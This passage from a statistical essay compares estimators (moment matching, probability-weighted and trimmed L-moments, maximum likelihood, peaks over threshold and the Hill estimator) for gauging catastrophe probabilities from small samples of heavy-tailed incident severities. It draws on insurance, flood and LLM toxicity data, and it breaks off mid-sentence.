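which is a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/α. Maximum likelihood gives α = 0.999, or ξ just above 1, so the fitted mean is infinite. Matching two percentiles of the data gives α = 0.94. Moment matching gives an α slightly above 2, because that is the lowest region it can reach. (The textbook prints 2.005, but solving its two moment equations gives 2.011. The slip makes no practical difference.)

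For claims above $1 million, the maximum likelihood fit gives a probability of 1 in 440, and the moment fit gives 1 in 1,500. The gap is much wider for a loss of $100 million, where the maximum likelihood fit gives 1 in 43,000 and the moment fit gives 1 in 15 million.

The maximum likelihood fit may be wrong about losses that large. If the Pareto model holds, the standard error of α is about 0.05, so the claims are compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean. But an α of 2 is nearly 20 standard errors from the estimate. The sample of 1,377 contains plenty of evidence that the tail is heavier than the moment fit allows, but moment matching can't use it.

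*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2024) reviews two other sets of losses. For 2,167 large fire insurance claims in Denmark, earlier studies estimated ξ to be between 0.5 and 0.71, so the variance is probably infinite. For 40 wind disasters in a classic actuarial dataset, estimates of ξ range from 1.26 to 1.65, which would make even the mean infinite.

The wind losses also show how little 40 observations can establish. Standard tests had not rejected the Pareto model for them. Klar's method estimates the tail index ξ from the losses above a threshold. If the losses followed a Pareto distribution, the estimate should stay roughly constant as the threshold rises, but it fell from 1.27 for all 40 losses to 0.79 for the 15 largest and 0.35 for the 10 largest. Klar concludes that the model is wrong for these data. Depending on the threshold, the same losses suggest an infinite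 mean, an infinite variance or neither.

None of these losses came from AI, but they show that tail indices above ½, the range in which moment matching fails, occur in ordinary property insurance. The insurance records are much longer and cleaner than any list of AI incidents.

### Adding up many incidents

A regulator could ask about the total harm in a year instead of the probability that one incident causes $100 million of harm. An analyst might hope that this avoids the far tail, because many moderate incidents can add up to a large total and the data contain plenty of them. It might then be enough to simulate years by drawing from the observed severities, which cuts the distribution off at the largest one.

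*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies the small probability that the sum of n independent severities with mean μ exceeds a high level γ. It compares this probability under the true severity distribution and under one cut off at a point u, as n grows. The paper proves that the truncated distribution works as a substitute when the tail is light but fails when the tail follows a power law.

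For a power law, the total must exceed its expected value by γ − nμ. If the cut-off u is smaller than this amount by a factor of about the square root of log n, the relative error approaches −1, so the cut-off model misses almost the entire probability. To be safe, u has to grow faster than γ − nμ. For light tails, u only has to grow as log n for the relative error to vanish.

Under a power law, an extreme total for the year most likely comes from one gigantic incident among ordinary ones, whereas under a light tail it most likely comes from many incidents that are somewhat worse than usual. Cutting off the power law's tail removes the gigantic incident, and the moderate ones can't replace it.

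Suppose there are 10 incidents a year, with exponential severities of mean 1. The yearly total exceeds 30 with a probability of about 7 in a million. One incident in 22,000 exceeds 10, and cutting the severity distribution off there lowers that probability by about 31 percent. If severities instead follow a power law with P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x)³, a yearly total above 115 has about the same probability. One incident in 22,000 then exceeds 27, and cutting the distribution off there lowers the probability of a total above 115 by more than 99 percent.

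This power law has a tail index of ξ = ⅓. Huang and colleagues prove the failure only for tail indices below ½, where the variance is finite. Missing the far tail therefore ruins the estimate even when the first two moments exist.

Their simulations used a sum of 10 severities and a target probability of about 1 in 100,000. For light-tailed distributions, 1,000 observations gave reasonable estimates. But for generalized Pareto distributions with ξ from 0.1 to 0.4, even 100,000 observations led to severe underestimates, and a million were barely enough.

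Huang and colleagues also tried to restore the missing tail by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest observations. They drew samples of 10,000 to a million values from a distribution with ξ = ¼ and calculated intervals that should have contained the true probability 95 percent of the time. When they fitted the tail by moments, the intervals contained it in 30 to 87 percent of runs, depending on sample size and threshold. Some of the shortfall arose because the exceedances only approximately followed a generalized Pareto distribution. Still, every sample was at least 500 times larger than the analyst's, and the true tail was much lighter than in the 20-incident example.

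### The objection that harm is bounded

No incident can destroy more than exists or kill more people than are alive, so every real severity distribution has a maximum and all its moments are finite. On this view, infinite variance is an artefact of an idealized formula, and moment matching is consistent if the model includes the maximum, because the moments being matched then exist.

The premise is correct, and so is the claim about consistency, provided the moments determine the parameters. What matters for 20 incidents is how much the maximum changes. Suppose that no harm in the example can exceed a billion units, or $100 trillion, which is roughly a year's output of the world economy. Count any larger severity as exactly a billion. The mean is now finite:

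$$E[\min(X, 10^9)] = \int_0^{10^9} \frac{dx}{1 + x} = \ln(1 + 10^9) \approx 20.7$$

That is more than five times the sample mean of 3.96. The true variance is now also finite, at about 2 billion, but the sample variance is 73.

The chance that any of 20 incidents would reach the cap is 2 in 100 million, so the analyst would almost certainly see the same 20 severities with or without it and make the same estimates. The cap also leaves the true probability of a $100 million catastrophe at 1 in 1,001, so the analyst would underestimate it by just as much.

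Because the estimator is consistent, enough data would correct this, and because the variance is finite, we can calculate how much. The analyst would need about 470 million incidents for the standard error of the sample mean to fall to 10 percent of the true mean, and about 33 billion to estimate the second moment with the same relative precision.

The simple formula would underestimate the risk even if the analyst knew the capped distribution's exact mean and variance. It would give ξ̂ = 0.5 to six decimal places, and the fitted probability would be 2.4 times too low for a catastrophe and about 2,300 times too low for harms above $100 billion. The generalized Pareto family doesn't contain the capped distribution, so the analyst would have to fit a family that includes the cap, and would still need hundreds of millions of incidents.

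Taleb reports a similar gap in data on wars, where the world's population limits the number of casualties. He and Pasquale Cirillo fitted the tail of the casualty distribution and calculated the mean it implied. For conflicts above various minimum sizes, this mean was between 3.4 and 3.8 times the sample mean. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail, but it shows that a sample mean can be several times too low even when severity has a firm upper limit.

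A bound helps when it is close to the data. If an insurance policy pays at most $10 million per incident, or 100 units, the mean payment in the example is ln(101), or 4.6, not far above the sample's 3.96. About 800 incidents would be enough to estimate this mean to within 10 percent. An insurer can price such a policy from its own records because the policy doesn't cover the part of a loss above $10 million.

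## How moment matching compares with other estimators in small samples

Other estimators might also fail with only 20 incidents, so the errors in the previous section aren't enough to reject moment matching. The best-known comparison for the generalized Pareto distribution favours moments. In 1987 J. R. M. Hosking and J. R. Wallis compared moment matching, maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moments on simulated samples. *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model* (Ashkar and Tatsambon, 2007) summarizes their results. In samples of fewer than 500, moments and probability-weighted moments had smaller bias and smaller typical errors than maximum likelihood. Moment matching did best when the tail index ξ was negative or near zero, and probability-weighted moments overtook it only when ξ was above 0.2. Hosking and Wallis recommended maximum likelihood only for very large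 samples with ξ below −0.2, and hydrologists, who fit this distribution to floods and storms, largely stopped using maximum likelihood.

Maximum likelihood performed poorly partly for numerical reasons. It has no closed formula for this distribution, so a computer has to search for the best parameters. With 15 observations and ξ = −0.4, Hosking and Wallis's search failed to converge in more than 41 percent of samples. Ashkar and Tatsambon repeated the comparison with a newer algorithm that never failed.

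### Averages weighted by rank

Probability-weighted moments avoid squaring the severities. For the generalized Pareto distribution the method needs two averages. One is the mean, written α₀. The other weights each severity by the share of the distribution that lies above it:

$$\alpha_1 = E\big[X\,(1 - F(X))\big], \qquad F(x) = P(X \le x)$$

To estimate α₁, the analyst sorts the n severities from smallest to largest, multiplies the j-th by (n − j)/(n − 1) and averages the results, using a formula given in *On fitting the Lomax distribution* (2022). The smallest severity gets a weight of 1 and the largest a weight of 0. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the solution for the parameters:

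$$\hat\xi = 2 - \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_0 - 2\alpha_1}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{2\alpha_0\alpha_1}{\alpha_0 - 2\alpha_1}$$

The denominator, α₀ − 2α₁, is half the average gap between two severities drawn at random, and it is also the second L-moment, λ₂. L-moments are combinations of the expected values of sorted observations, and they describe a distribution's location, spread and shape much as ordinary moments do. The first L-moment, λ₁, is the mean, so the estimate of the tail index is 2 − λ₁/λ₂. For this distribution, matching L-moments is the same method as matching probability-weighted moments.

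The three incidents from earlier cost $1 million, $1 million and $4 million, so their mean is $2 million. The gaps between the three pairs are $0, $3 million and $3 million, which average $2 million. λ₂ is half that average, or $1 million, so ξ̂ is 0 and the fitted distribution is exponential. For the same incidents, ordinary moments give ξ̂ = −0.5 and a maximum severity of $6 million.

L-moments exist whenever the mean does, which for this distribution requires ξ below 1. *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis* (2019) reports that sample L-moments often have roughly normal errors with as few as 20 observations. The L-moment estimate of ξ can't exceed 1, as Hosking (2005) points out in *Some Theory and Practical Uses of Trimmed L-moments*, but this limit is higher than the one for moment matching.

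### Where the usual error bars hold

Each method's standard errors are valid only for some tail indices:

| Method | Standard errors hold for |
|---|---|
| Moment matching | ξ below ¼ |
| Probability-weighted moments | ξ below ½ |
| Maximum likelihood | ξ above −½ |

Moment matching is subject to the limit derived earlier because the error of the sample variance depends on the fourth moment. Probability-weighted moments use each severity only to the first power, so their errors depend on the average of X², which is finite if ξ is below ½.

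Maximum likelihood has no upper limit on ξ because it uses the severities through the logarithm of 1 + ξx/σ, which grows very slowly. In the artificial list of 20 incidents, the largest accounts for 86 percent of the second sample moment but only 19 percent of the sum of these logarithms at the fitted parameters. The lower limit of −½ concerns bounded distributions, whose maximum, −σ/ξ, depends on the parameters being estimated. The standard theory fails if the density drops too abruptly at that maximum. Belzile and Davison warn that even where the theory holds, the normal approximation can be poor and the bias large in small samples.

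These limits apply to the true ξ, which the analyst doesn't know, so software has to check the estimate instead. NAG's *G07BFF*, a routine in a commercial library of numerical programs, returns standard errors for a moment fit only if ξ̂ is below ¼. But moment matching tends to underestimate ξ when the tail is heavy, so a fit can pass this check even when the true ξ is above the limit. Without the largest of the 20 artificial incidents, the moment formula gives ξ̂ = 0.249, just below the limit, although the true ξ is 1.

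### The comparison repeated

Ashkar and Tatsambon drew 1,000 samples for each combination of sample size n (15 to 100) and tail index ξ (−0.4 to 0.4). They estimated the 1-in-100 severity, the level that one incident in 100 exceeds. The errors below are root mean square errors divided by the true severity. The last column gives the percentage of moment fits that were infeasible because an observation lay above the fitted maximum.

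| ξ | n | Moments | Probability-weighted moments | Maximum likelihood | Infeasible moment fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.15 | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0% |
| 0 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 2.9% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| −0.4 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 13.5% |
| −0.4 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 15.9% |

The faulty search therefore does not fully explain the 1987 result. With 15 observations and the heaviest tail tested, moment matching had an error of 72 percent and maximum likelihood 115 percent. An analyst estimating a 1-in-100 severity from 15 incidents would have good reason to prefer moment matching to maximum likelihood if they knew that ξ was no more than 0.4. An error of 72 percent is still large, and a variant of probability-weighted moments that P. F. Rasmussen devised for estimating rare severities had an error of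 53 percent.

The ranking is different for more common events. For the 1-in-10 severity, again with ξ = 0.4 and n = 15, moment matching had the largest error of the three methods, at 0.62, compared with 0.42 for maximum likelihood and 0.38 for probability-weighted moments. Moment matching did relatively better the further the estimate went beyond the data, which is odd for a method that depends so much on the largest observation.

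The ceiling on ξ̂ probably explains much of this. With 15 observations, moment matching can't return a tail index above 0.46. Maximum likelihood has no such limit, and its standard error for ξ at this setting is about 0.36. Overestimating ξ by one standard error gives ξ̂ = 0.76, which makes the estimated 1-in-100 severity more than three times the true value if σ is unchanged. Root mean square error squares errors before averaging them, so a few large overestimates can dominate the result. The ceiling prevents these overestimates, and it does little harm here because the true value of 0.4 is just below it.

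### Infeasible fits and plausible wrong ones

D. J. Dupuis drew attention to infeasible estimates in 1996, using samples of 500 to 10,000. Gupta and Kundu (1999), in *Feasibility of the method of moment estimators*, objected to Dupuis's calculation, which took the probability that one observation falls below the fitted maximum and raised it to the n-th power. This treats the comparisons as independent, but they all use the same fitted maximum, which depends on every observation. Ashkar and Tatsambon avoided the problem by counting infeasible fits directly.

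In their counts, infeasible fits occurred mostly with bounded severities. At ξ = −0.4, between 13 and 16 percent of moment fits were infeasible, and larger samples didn't lower the rate. At ξ = 0.4, the rate was below 1 percent. Probability-weighted moments did worse at ξ = −0.4, with 17 to 22 percent of fits infeasible. Maximum likelihood produced no infeasible fits at any setting, since parameters that make an observation impossible give the whole sample a likelihood of zero.

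This matters for harm scored on a fixed scale, such as ratings from 1 to 5. A distribution fitted to such scores may well have a maximum below a score that has already occurred. But the analyst knows where the scale ends, so the error is easy to catch and avoid.

With heavy tails, moment matching is more likely to give a wrong fit that the data don't contradict. Gupta and Kundu drew 10,000 samples of 15 observations from a distribution with ξ = 0.4. In 31 percent of them, moment matching gave a negative ξ̂, which implies a maximum severity, although the true distribution has none. Fewer than 1 percent of Ashkar and Tatsambon's fits at the same setting were infeasible, so nearly all of these false maximums must lie above every observation. If the catastrophe threshold is above the false maximum, the fitted catastrophe rate is exactly zero, and checking the fit against the recorded incidents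 won't reveal the mistake.

*permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026), a method for estimating very small probabilities in statistical tests, prevents such zeros by forcing the fitted maximum above the value of interest. The analyst must then choose the margin, which makes the calculation unstable if it is too small and overstates the probability if it is too large. A constraint of this kind guarantees an estimated catastrophe rate above zero, but the analyst can't use it to learn whether the true severity distribution has a maximum.

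### How far the favourable result reaches

Ashkar and Tatsambon's simulations stop at ξ = 0.4, where the variance is finite. If the true ξ were 1, the ceiling on moment matching's estimate of ξ, which helped it at 0.4, would guarantee a large underestimate. Moment matching can therefore have a low average error over the limited range simulated and still be unable to represent heavier tails.

*Improving Probability-Weighted Moment Methods for the Generalized Extreme Value Distribution* (Diebolt, Guillou and colleagues, 2008) recounts a similar criticism of probability-weighted moments, made by S. G. Coles and M. J. Dixon in 1999. It concerned a related distribution that describes the largest value in each of many blocks of data, such as the highest daily rainfall in each year. Coles and Dixon argued that probability-weighted moments assume in advance that ξ is below 1, and that the same assumption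 could be added to maximum likelihood. In their simulations, maximum likelihood with a penalty on high values of ξ then did better. On this view, part of the small-sample advantage of probability-weighted moments comes from their unstated assumption about ξ.

Diebolt and colleagues replied that the true ξ is never known in practice, so it is better to remove restrictions than to add them. They were defending their own generalized version of probability-weighted moments, which remains valid for larger ξ, but their argument also counts against ordinary moment matching, which has the tightest restriction of all. They simulated samples of 15 to 100 observations with ξ as high as 1.2. Ordinary probability-weighted moments performed poorly there, and maximum likelihood estimates of ξ varied very widely even with 100 observations. Only the generalized version gave reasonable estimates of ξ, and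 it needed about 50 observations or more. None of the three methods was reliable for a tail this heavy with 15 or 25 observations.

Moment matching can be inaccurate even when ξ is well below 1. Peschel and colleagues fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to samples of 25 to 1,000 observations, with ξ from −0.6 to 0.6. Moment matching was among the most accurate methods near ξ = 0, but its accuracy fell quickly as ξ moved away from 0, particularly for positive ξ. *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models* (2021) cites earlier work on floods that found a large negative bias in moment estimates when ξ exceeded 0.3.

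Peschel and colleagues also found that maximum likelihood was less accurate than the best alternatives with 50 observations or fewer, consistent with the 1987 result. Those alternatives included the likelihood moment estimator, which combines maximum likelihood with moment matching and was nearly the most accurate method across the whole range of ξ. An analyst who distrusts maximum likelihood in small samples therefore has options other than matching the mean and variance.

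The other limit is rarity, since a catastrophe rate may require estimating a 1-in-1,000 severity or a rarer one. Rasmussen compared methods at 1 in 1,000, and moment matching beat his variant of probability-weighted moments for tail indices between −0.3 and 0.3, the range he considered most common in practice. Outside that range, moment matching's underestimate can grow quickly with rarity. For example, on the 20 artificial incidents, it underestimates the 1-in-100 severity by a factor of about 3 and the 1-in-1,000 severity by a factor of about 12.

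### The 20 incidents under four estimators

Trimmed L-moments can also handle very heavy tails. Elamir and Seheult defined them in 2003, and Hosking used them to fit the generalized Pareto distribution. They replace the mean with the expected value of a smaller member of a random group. The simplest version for losses uses the expected value of the smaller of two randomly chosen severities, so one enormous severity has much less influence. The estimates exist for ξ up to 2 and have simple formulas. In Hosking's simulations with 100 observations, heavier tails called for more trimming, and each version beat maximum likelihood over some range of ξ. The analyst therefore needs some idea of the tail index to choose a version.

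The next table shows the results of applying four methods to the 20 artificial incidents. A catastrophe is again a harm above $100 million, and its true probability is 1 in 1,001.

| Method | ξ̂ from all 20 | Catastrophe probability, all 20 | Catastrophe probability, smallest 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 0.39 | 1 in 438,000 | 1 in 660 million |
| Probability-weighted moments | 0.73 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 217,000 |
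| Trimmed L-moments | 0.93 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 7,300 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.93 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 90,000 |

Moment matching is by far the worst of the estimators. At 10 incidents a year, probability-weighted moments give an estimate of one catastrophe every 770 years and maximum likelihood gives one every 150 years, while the true rate is one every 100 years.

However, this list makes maximum likelihood and trimmed L-moments look more accurate than they usually would be. Its severities are spaced evenly through the true distribution, and a random sample would be less regular. The standard formula for the error of the maximum likelihood estimate ξ̂, (1 + ξ)/√n, gives 0.43 here. Moving ξ̂ by that amount, and adjusting σ̂ to match, either raises the estimated catastrophe probability from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 240 or lowers it to 1 in 170,000. Deleting the largest incident also lowers the maximum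 likelihood estimate of that probability by a factor of about 60. The two methods avoid the systematic underestimate that the ceiling causes, but their estimates from 20 incidents are still very imprecise.

### A test with much larger samples

In the simulations described earlier, Huang and colleagues compared three of these methods by how often their 95 percent intervals contained the true probability, which was about 6 in 100 million. They fitted the tail to the largest 5, 1 or 0.5 percent of the observations, so a sample of 10,000 left 500, 100 or 50 for the fit. At that sample size, the moment intervals contained the true probability in only 60 to 67 percent of runs, compared with about 90 percent for the other two methods. Each setting had only 30 runs, so small differences mean little, but this gap appeared at all three thresholds.

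The more reliable intervals were extremely wide. When the fit used the largest 1 percent of 10,000 observations, the average interval was nearly 600 times as wide as the target probability for maximum likelihood, about 190 times as wide for probability-weighted moments, and about 22 times as wide for moment matching. Moment matching's intervals missed the true probability most often, even though their narrowness made the method look the most precise.

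With a million observations, the choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of estimator. When Huang and colleagues fitted the largest 5 percent, moment intervals contained the true probability in 30 percent of runs, and intervals from maximum likelihood and probability-weighted moments never did. The generalized Pareto distribution was only an approximation that far down the tail. The intervals from the other two methods had narrowed around the wrong value, while the moment intervals were still wide enough to sometimes include the right one. When only the largest 0.5 percent were fitted, coverage rose to 97 percent for both of the other methods and 87 percent for moments.

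## Estimating the tail from the largest incidents

All four fits to the 20 artificial incidents used the whole list, but the generalized Pareto distribution usually describes only the upper part of a severity distribution. Small incidents may follow a different pattern. A chatbot misquoting a refund policy and a defect halting thousands of firms have different causes, and a curve that fits small incidents well may be badly wrong about large ones. An analyst can avoid part of this problem by fitting the distribution to only the largest incidents.

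### Peaks over threshold

Statisticians call this approach peaks over threshold. McNeil (1997) applied it to Danish fire insurance claims in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, with reinsurers in mind, since they often cover only the top layer of a large loss. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u.
2. Keep the exceedances, the k incidents out of n with a severity above u, and subtract u from each.
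3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these k excesses to get ξ̂ and σ̂.
4. Extrapolate to the catastrophe level c.

The last step multiplies the share of incidents above the threshold by the fitted probability that such an incident goes on to exceed c:

$$\hat P(X > c) = \frac{k}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\hat\xi\,(c-u)}{\hat\sigma}\right)^{-1/\hat\xi}$$

For example, if the threshold for the artificial incidents is $1 million, or 10 units, one incident in 11 exceeds it, and the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1 and σ = 11. The chance that an exceedance is a catastrophe is then 1 in 91, and 1/11 × 1/91 gives 1 in 1,001, the true probability. The extrapolation is exact with the right parameters, but in practice the analyst has to estimate ξ and σ from incidents that are all far smaller than a catastrophe.

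The method relies on the theorem from extreme value theory mentioned earlier, that the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) introduced the method under a condition that all common continuous distributions satisfy. The analyst therefore doesn't have to guess whether severities are lognormal, exponential or something else. In an earlier example, that guess changed the estimated catastrophe rate more than tenfold.

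The theorem describes a limit, though, and doesn't establish how high the threshold must be. In Taleb's version, the largest absolute difference between the two probabilities shrinks to zero. A difference of 0.001 hardly matters for a typical exceedance. But if one exceedance in 1,000 is a catastrophe, an error that size could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

The fit also assumes that severities are independent draws from a fixed distribution. AI incidents may violate both assumptions, because one defect in a popular model can cause many incidents and developers keep replacing models.

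### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the excesses don't follow a generalized Pareto distribution and the estimate is biased. If it is too high, few exceedances remain and the estimate is very noisy.

If the excesses over u follow the distribution exactly, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). In the artificial example, σ rises from 1 at a threshold of zero to 11 at a threshold of 10, while ξ stays at 1. An analyst can therefore plot ξ̂ against the threshold and choose the lowest threshold above which ξ̂ stays roughly constant.

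The plot can be hard to read with real data. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) discusses a notorious case, 154 flood peaks on the River Nidd between 1934 and 1969. The estimate ξ̂ falls from about 0.5 at low thresholds, which is a very heavy tail, to about −0.5 at high thresholds, which implies a maximum possible flood.

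Murphy and colleagues ran three automatic methods of choosing a threshold on these floods. Their own method always chose a low threshold and gave ξ̂ = 0.26. Another gave ξ̂ = 0.20 at the lowest threshold, but its choice changed with the list of candidate thresholds. The third failed on four of the seven lists they tried. On the other three, its choice ranged from the lowest threshold to one that left about 15 floods. The estimate from those 15 was −0.15, and its 95 percent interval, from −1.00 to 0.70, included both tails with a hard maximum and tails with infinite variance.

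Most analysts choose a threshold and then calculate error bars as if they had known it in advance. Murphy and colleagues tested this practice on 500 simulated samples of 1,000 observations, drawn from a distribution whose tail was exactly generalized Pareto above a certain point. They estimated the levels that one observation in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 would exceed. When they treated the chosen threshold as known, their 95 percent intervals contained the true level in only 79 to 83 percent of samples. When they resampled the data and chose the threshold again each time, the intervals were about 50 to 60 percent wider and contained the true level in 94 to 95 percent of samples.

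That correction works if some threshold in the data is high enough. For samples of 2,000 from a normal distribution, whose tail approaches its limiting form very slowly, the usual intervals contained the true level in 75 percent of samples for the least extreme level and 51 percent for the most extreme. Allowing for the choice of threshold raised these figures to 87 and 76 percent. The remaining shortfall is due to bias, which widening the intervals to account for sampling error doesn't remove.

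Another popular diagnostic plots the average excess over a threshold against the threshold, which gives a straight line for a generalized Pareto distribution. Klar points out that this plot is meaningless if ξ is 1 or more, because the mean it estimates is then infinite. An analyst who avoids moment matching but uses this plot to choose the threshold still relies on the mean being finite.

### Matching the moments of logarithms

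Raw moments fail on heavy tails because they give the largest severities so much weight. Taking logarithms reduces that weight. An incident 1,000 times as severe as the threshold is 100 times as severe as one at 10 times the threshold, but the natural logarithm of its ratio to the threshold is only three times as large (6.9 versus 2.3).

Bruce Hill used this in 1975. Suppose that severities above a threshold u follow an exact power law, so that an exceedance is larger than x with probability (x/u) to the power −1/ξ. The log-excess, log(X/u), then has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The course notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* give all its moments:

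$$E\left[\left(\log\frac{X}{u}\right)^{j}\right] = j!\,\xi^{\,j}$$

These are finite for every j and every positive ξ, even when X itself has an infinite mean. Setting the first of them equal to its sample average gives the Hill estimator,

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{X_i}{u}$$

where the sum runs over the k exceedances. This is the method of moments, applied to the logarithms of the severities. For an exact power law it is also the maximum likelihood estimate. So the trouble in the earlier sections came from matching moments of raw severity, and moment matching as such is not at fault.

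The 20 artificial incidents allow a direct comparison. Their distribution has P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x), so 1 + X follows an exact power law above 1. An analyst who knows this can add one unit to each severity and average the logarithms. The mean of log(1 + x) is 0.98, close to the true ξ of 1. The estimated probability of a catastrophe is

$$\hat P(X > 1{,}000) = 1{,}001^{-1/0.98} \approx 0.0009$$

or about 1 in 1,100, when the truth is 1 in 1,001. Matching the raw mean and variance of the same 20 incidents gave 1 in 438,000.

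The logarithmic fit also depends much less on the largest incident. Removing that incident lowers the estimated probability by a factor of about 3, to 1 in 3,700, whereas it lowered the raw-moment estimate by a factor of about 1,500.

But an estimate from 20 incidents is very uncertain. The standard error of the Hill estimate is ξ/√k, or about 0.22 here, so an approximate 95 percent interval for ξ runs from 0.55 to 1.41. The probability of a catastrophe per incident is about 4 in a million at the lower end of that interval and about 8 in 1,000 at the upper end. At 10 incidents a year, the rate could be anywhere from one catastrophe in 27,000 years to one in 13 years.

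That interval assumes normal errors. Taleb shows that the average logarithm of power-law data follows a gamma distribution at any sample size, so the interval can be calculated exactly. The exact interval for ξ is 0.66 to 1.61, which gives a probability of catastrophe between 1 in 34,000 and 1 in 73. Both ends of that probability range are higher than before, and the upper end is nearly twice as high.

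Taleb adds that a good estimate of the tail index doesn't need a large sample. That is fair for judging roughly how heavy the tail is, since an error of 22 percent is small compared with the errors of a sample mean under such a tail. Estimating a catastrophe rate requires a more precise ξ̂ because ξ appears in an exponent. Lowering ξ̂ by one standard error divides the estimated probability by almost 8, and raising it by one standard error multiplies the probability by almost 4.

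### When the scale and threshold are unknown

A real analyst wouldn't know that one unit is the right amount to add. Adding half a unit and measuring the log-excess over half a unit gives ξ̂ = 1.37 and a catastrophe probability of 1 in 260. Using two units gives ξ̂ = 0.68 and a probability of 1 in 9,900. Getting the scale wrong by a factor of two therefore changes the estimated probability by a factor of 4 to 9.

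The analyst can instead estimate the scale along with ξ by maximum likelihood. The standard error of ξ̂ then rises from ξ/√k to (1 + ξ)/√k, which doubles it when ξ is 1. For the 20 incidents, the maximum likelihood estimate was 0.93, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.08 to 1.78. The distribution is nearly exponential at the low end of that interval and has an infinite mean at the high end.

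The effect on the catastrophe probability is even larger. With 20 incidents, the delta method gives a 95 percent interval that extends by a factor of about 20 in each direction if the scale is known and about 120 if it isn't. Both figures assume that the 20 severities follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly.

The Hill estimator can use raw severities far above one unit directly, which avoids estimating the scale. X and 1 + X are almost the same there, so the severities are close to a power law. The next table applies the estimator to the 20 incidents. Each row takes the next-largest severity as the threshold.

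| Incidents kept | Threshold | ξ̂ | Standard error, relative to ξ̂ | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $471,000 | 1.16 | 58% | 1 in 680 |
| 5 | $264,000 | 1.21 | 45% | 1 in 540 |
| 10 | $90,000 | 1.45 | 32% | 1 in 250 |
| 15 | $29,000 | 1.96 | 26% | 1 in 84 |
| 19 | $2,600 | 3.86 | 23% | 1 in 16 |

Keeping more incidents makes the estimate look more precise but moves it further from the true value. With 19 incidents, the estimate is almost four times too high because the distribution of small severities is far from a power law. The evenly spaced list also makes the estimates in the top rows look more reliable than they are, since estimates from three or five incidents would vary widely in a random sample.

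*Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* works out the best compromise for large samples. For this distribution, its formula gives a threshold of (n/2) to the power 1/3. With 2,000 incidents, the threshold is 10 units, which keeps about 180 of them, and the typical error in ξ̂ is about 0.09. With 20 incidents, the formula suggests a threshold of about 2 units, which keeps six or seven of them, and the typical error is at least 0.4. The error shrinks only as n to the power −1/3, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

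To use the formula, however, the analyst must already know ξ and how quickly the distribution approaches a power law. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, therefore study the practical alternative of plotting the estimate against the number of observations kept and looking for a flat stretch. They find that the plot works best when the data come from a power law or something very close to one. For 5,000 draws from one heavy-tailed distribution, they write that a reader would need to be "paranormal" to find the true value with confidence. They recommend also drawing a version with the number of observations on a logarithmic scale, which gives the highest thresholds more room and often helps.

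For some distributions, such a plot can look flat over a wide range while every value on it is wrong. *Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) describes one that statisticians call the "Hill horror" distribution, in which one observation in t exceeds a power of t multiplied by log t. If ξ is 1 and the analyst keeps the largest 5 percent of a huge sample, the Hill estimate is about 1.26. Keeping only the largest one in a million still gives about 1.07.

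Light tails cause a worse problem. Log-excesses are always positive, so the Hill estimate is also always positive and indicates a heavy tail even when there isn't one. For exponential severities, whose ξ is zero, the estimate from the largest quarter of a big sample is about 0.47. The good result for the 20 incidents depended on their severities following a power law.

An estimator that also uses the average squared log-excess can detect light tails. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) gives its formula. With H for the Hill estimate and H₂ for the average squared log-excess,

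$$\hat\xi = H + 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{H^2}{H_2}\right)^{-1}$$

This estimator, called the "moments estimator", matches the first two moments on the logarithmic scale. For a power law, H₂ is twice the square of H, so in a large sample the last two terms cancel and leave the Hill estimate. For other distributions, those terms correct the Hill estimate, and the estimator is consistent for positive, zero and negative ξ. On the 10 largest artificial incidents it gives 0.99, compared with 1.45 for Hill. But it gives 0.71 on the 5 largest and 1.22 on the 15 largest, so the choice of threshold still matters.

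### A difference that disappeared with more data

In one experiment, reported in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested tail estimates on the output of language models. Zhou asked whether two models with the same average toxicity and equally bad worst answers could still differ in tail index. If so, the tail index would give evaluators information that simpler statistics don't.

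Zhou gave each of four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. This is a standard set of sentence openings that can lead a model to write toxic text. An automatic classifier called Detoxify scored each completion for toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou treated the score as a severity and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores by maximum likelihood.

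Before the main runs, Zhou fixed the rules for accepting a difference in ξ between two models. The models had to match closely in average score and in the average of their worst tenth of scores. Each needed at least 500 exceedances and had to pass the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether the distribution fits. The estimates of ξ had to stay within 0.05 when the threshold moved slightly. The two estimates also had to differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

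The sample size came from the standard error given above. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference Δ in ξ between two models, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, each model needs at least

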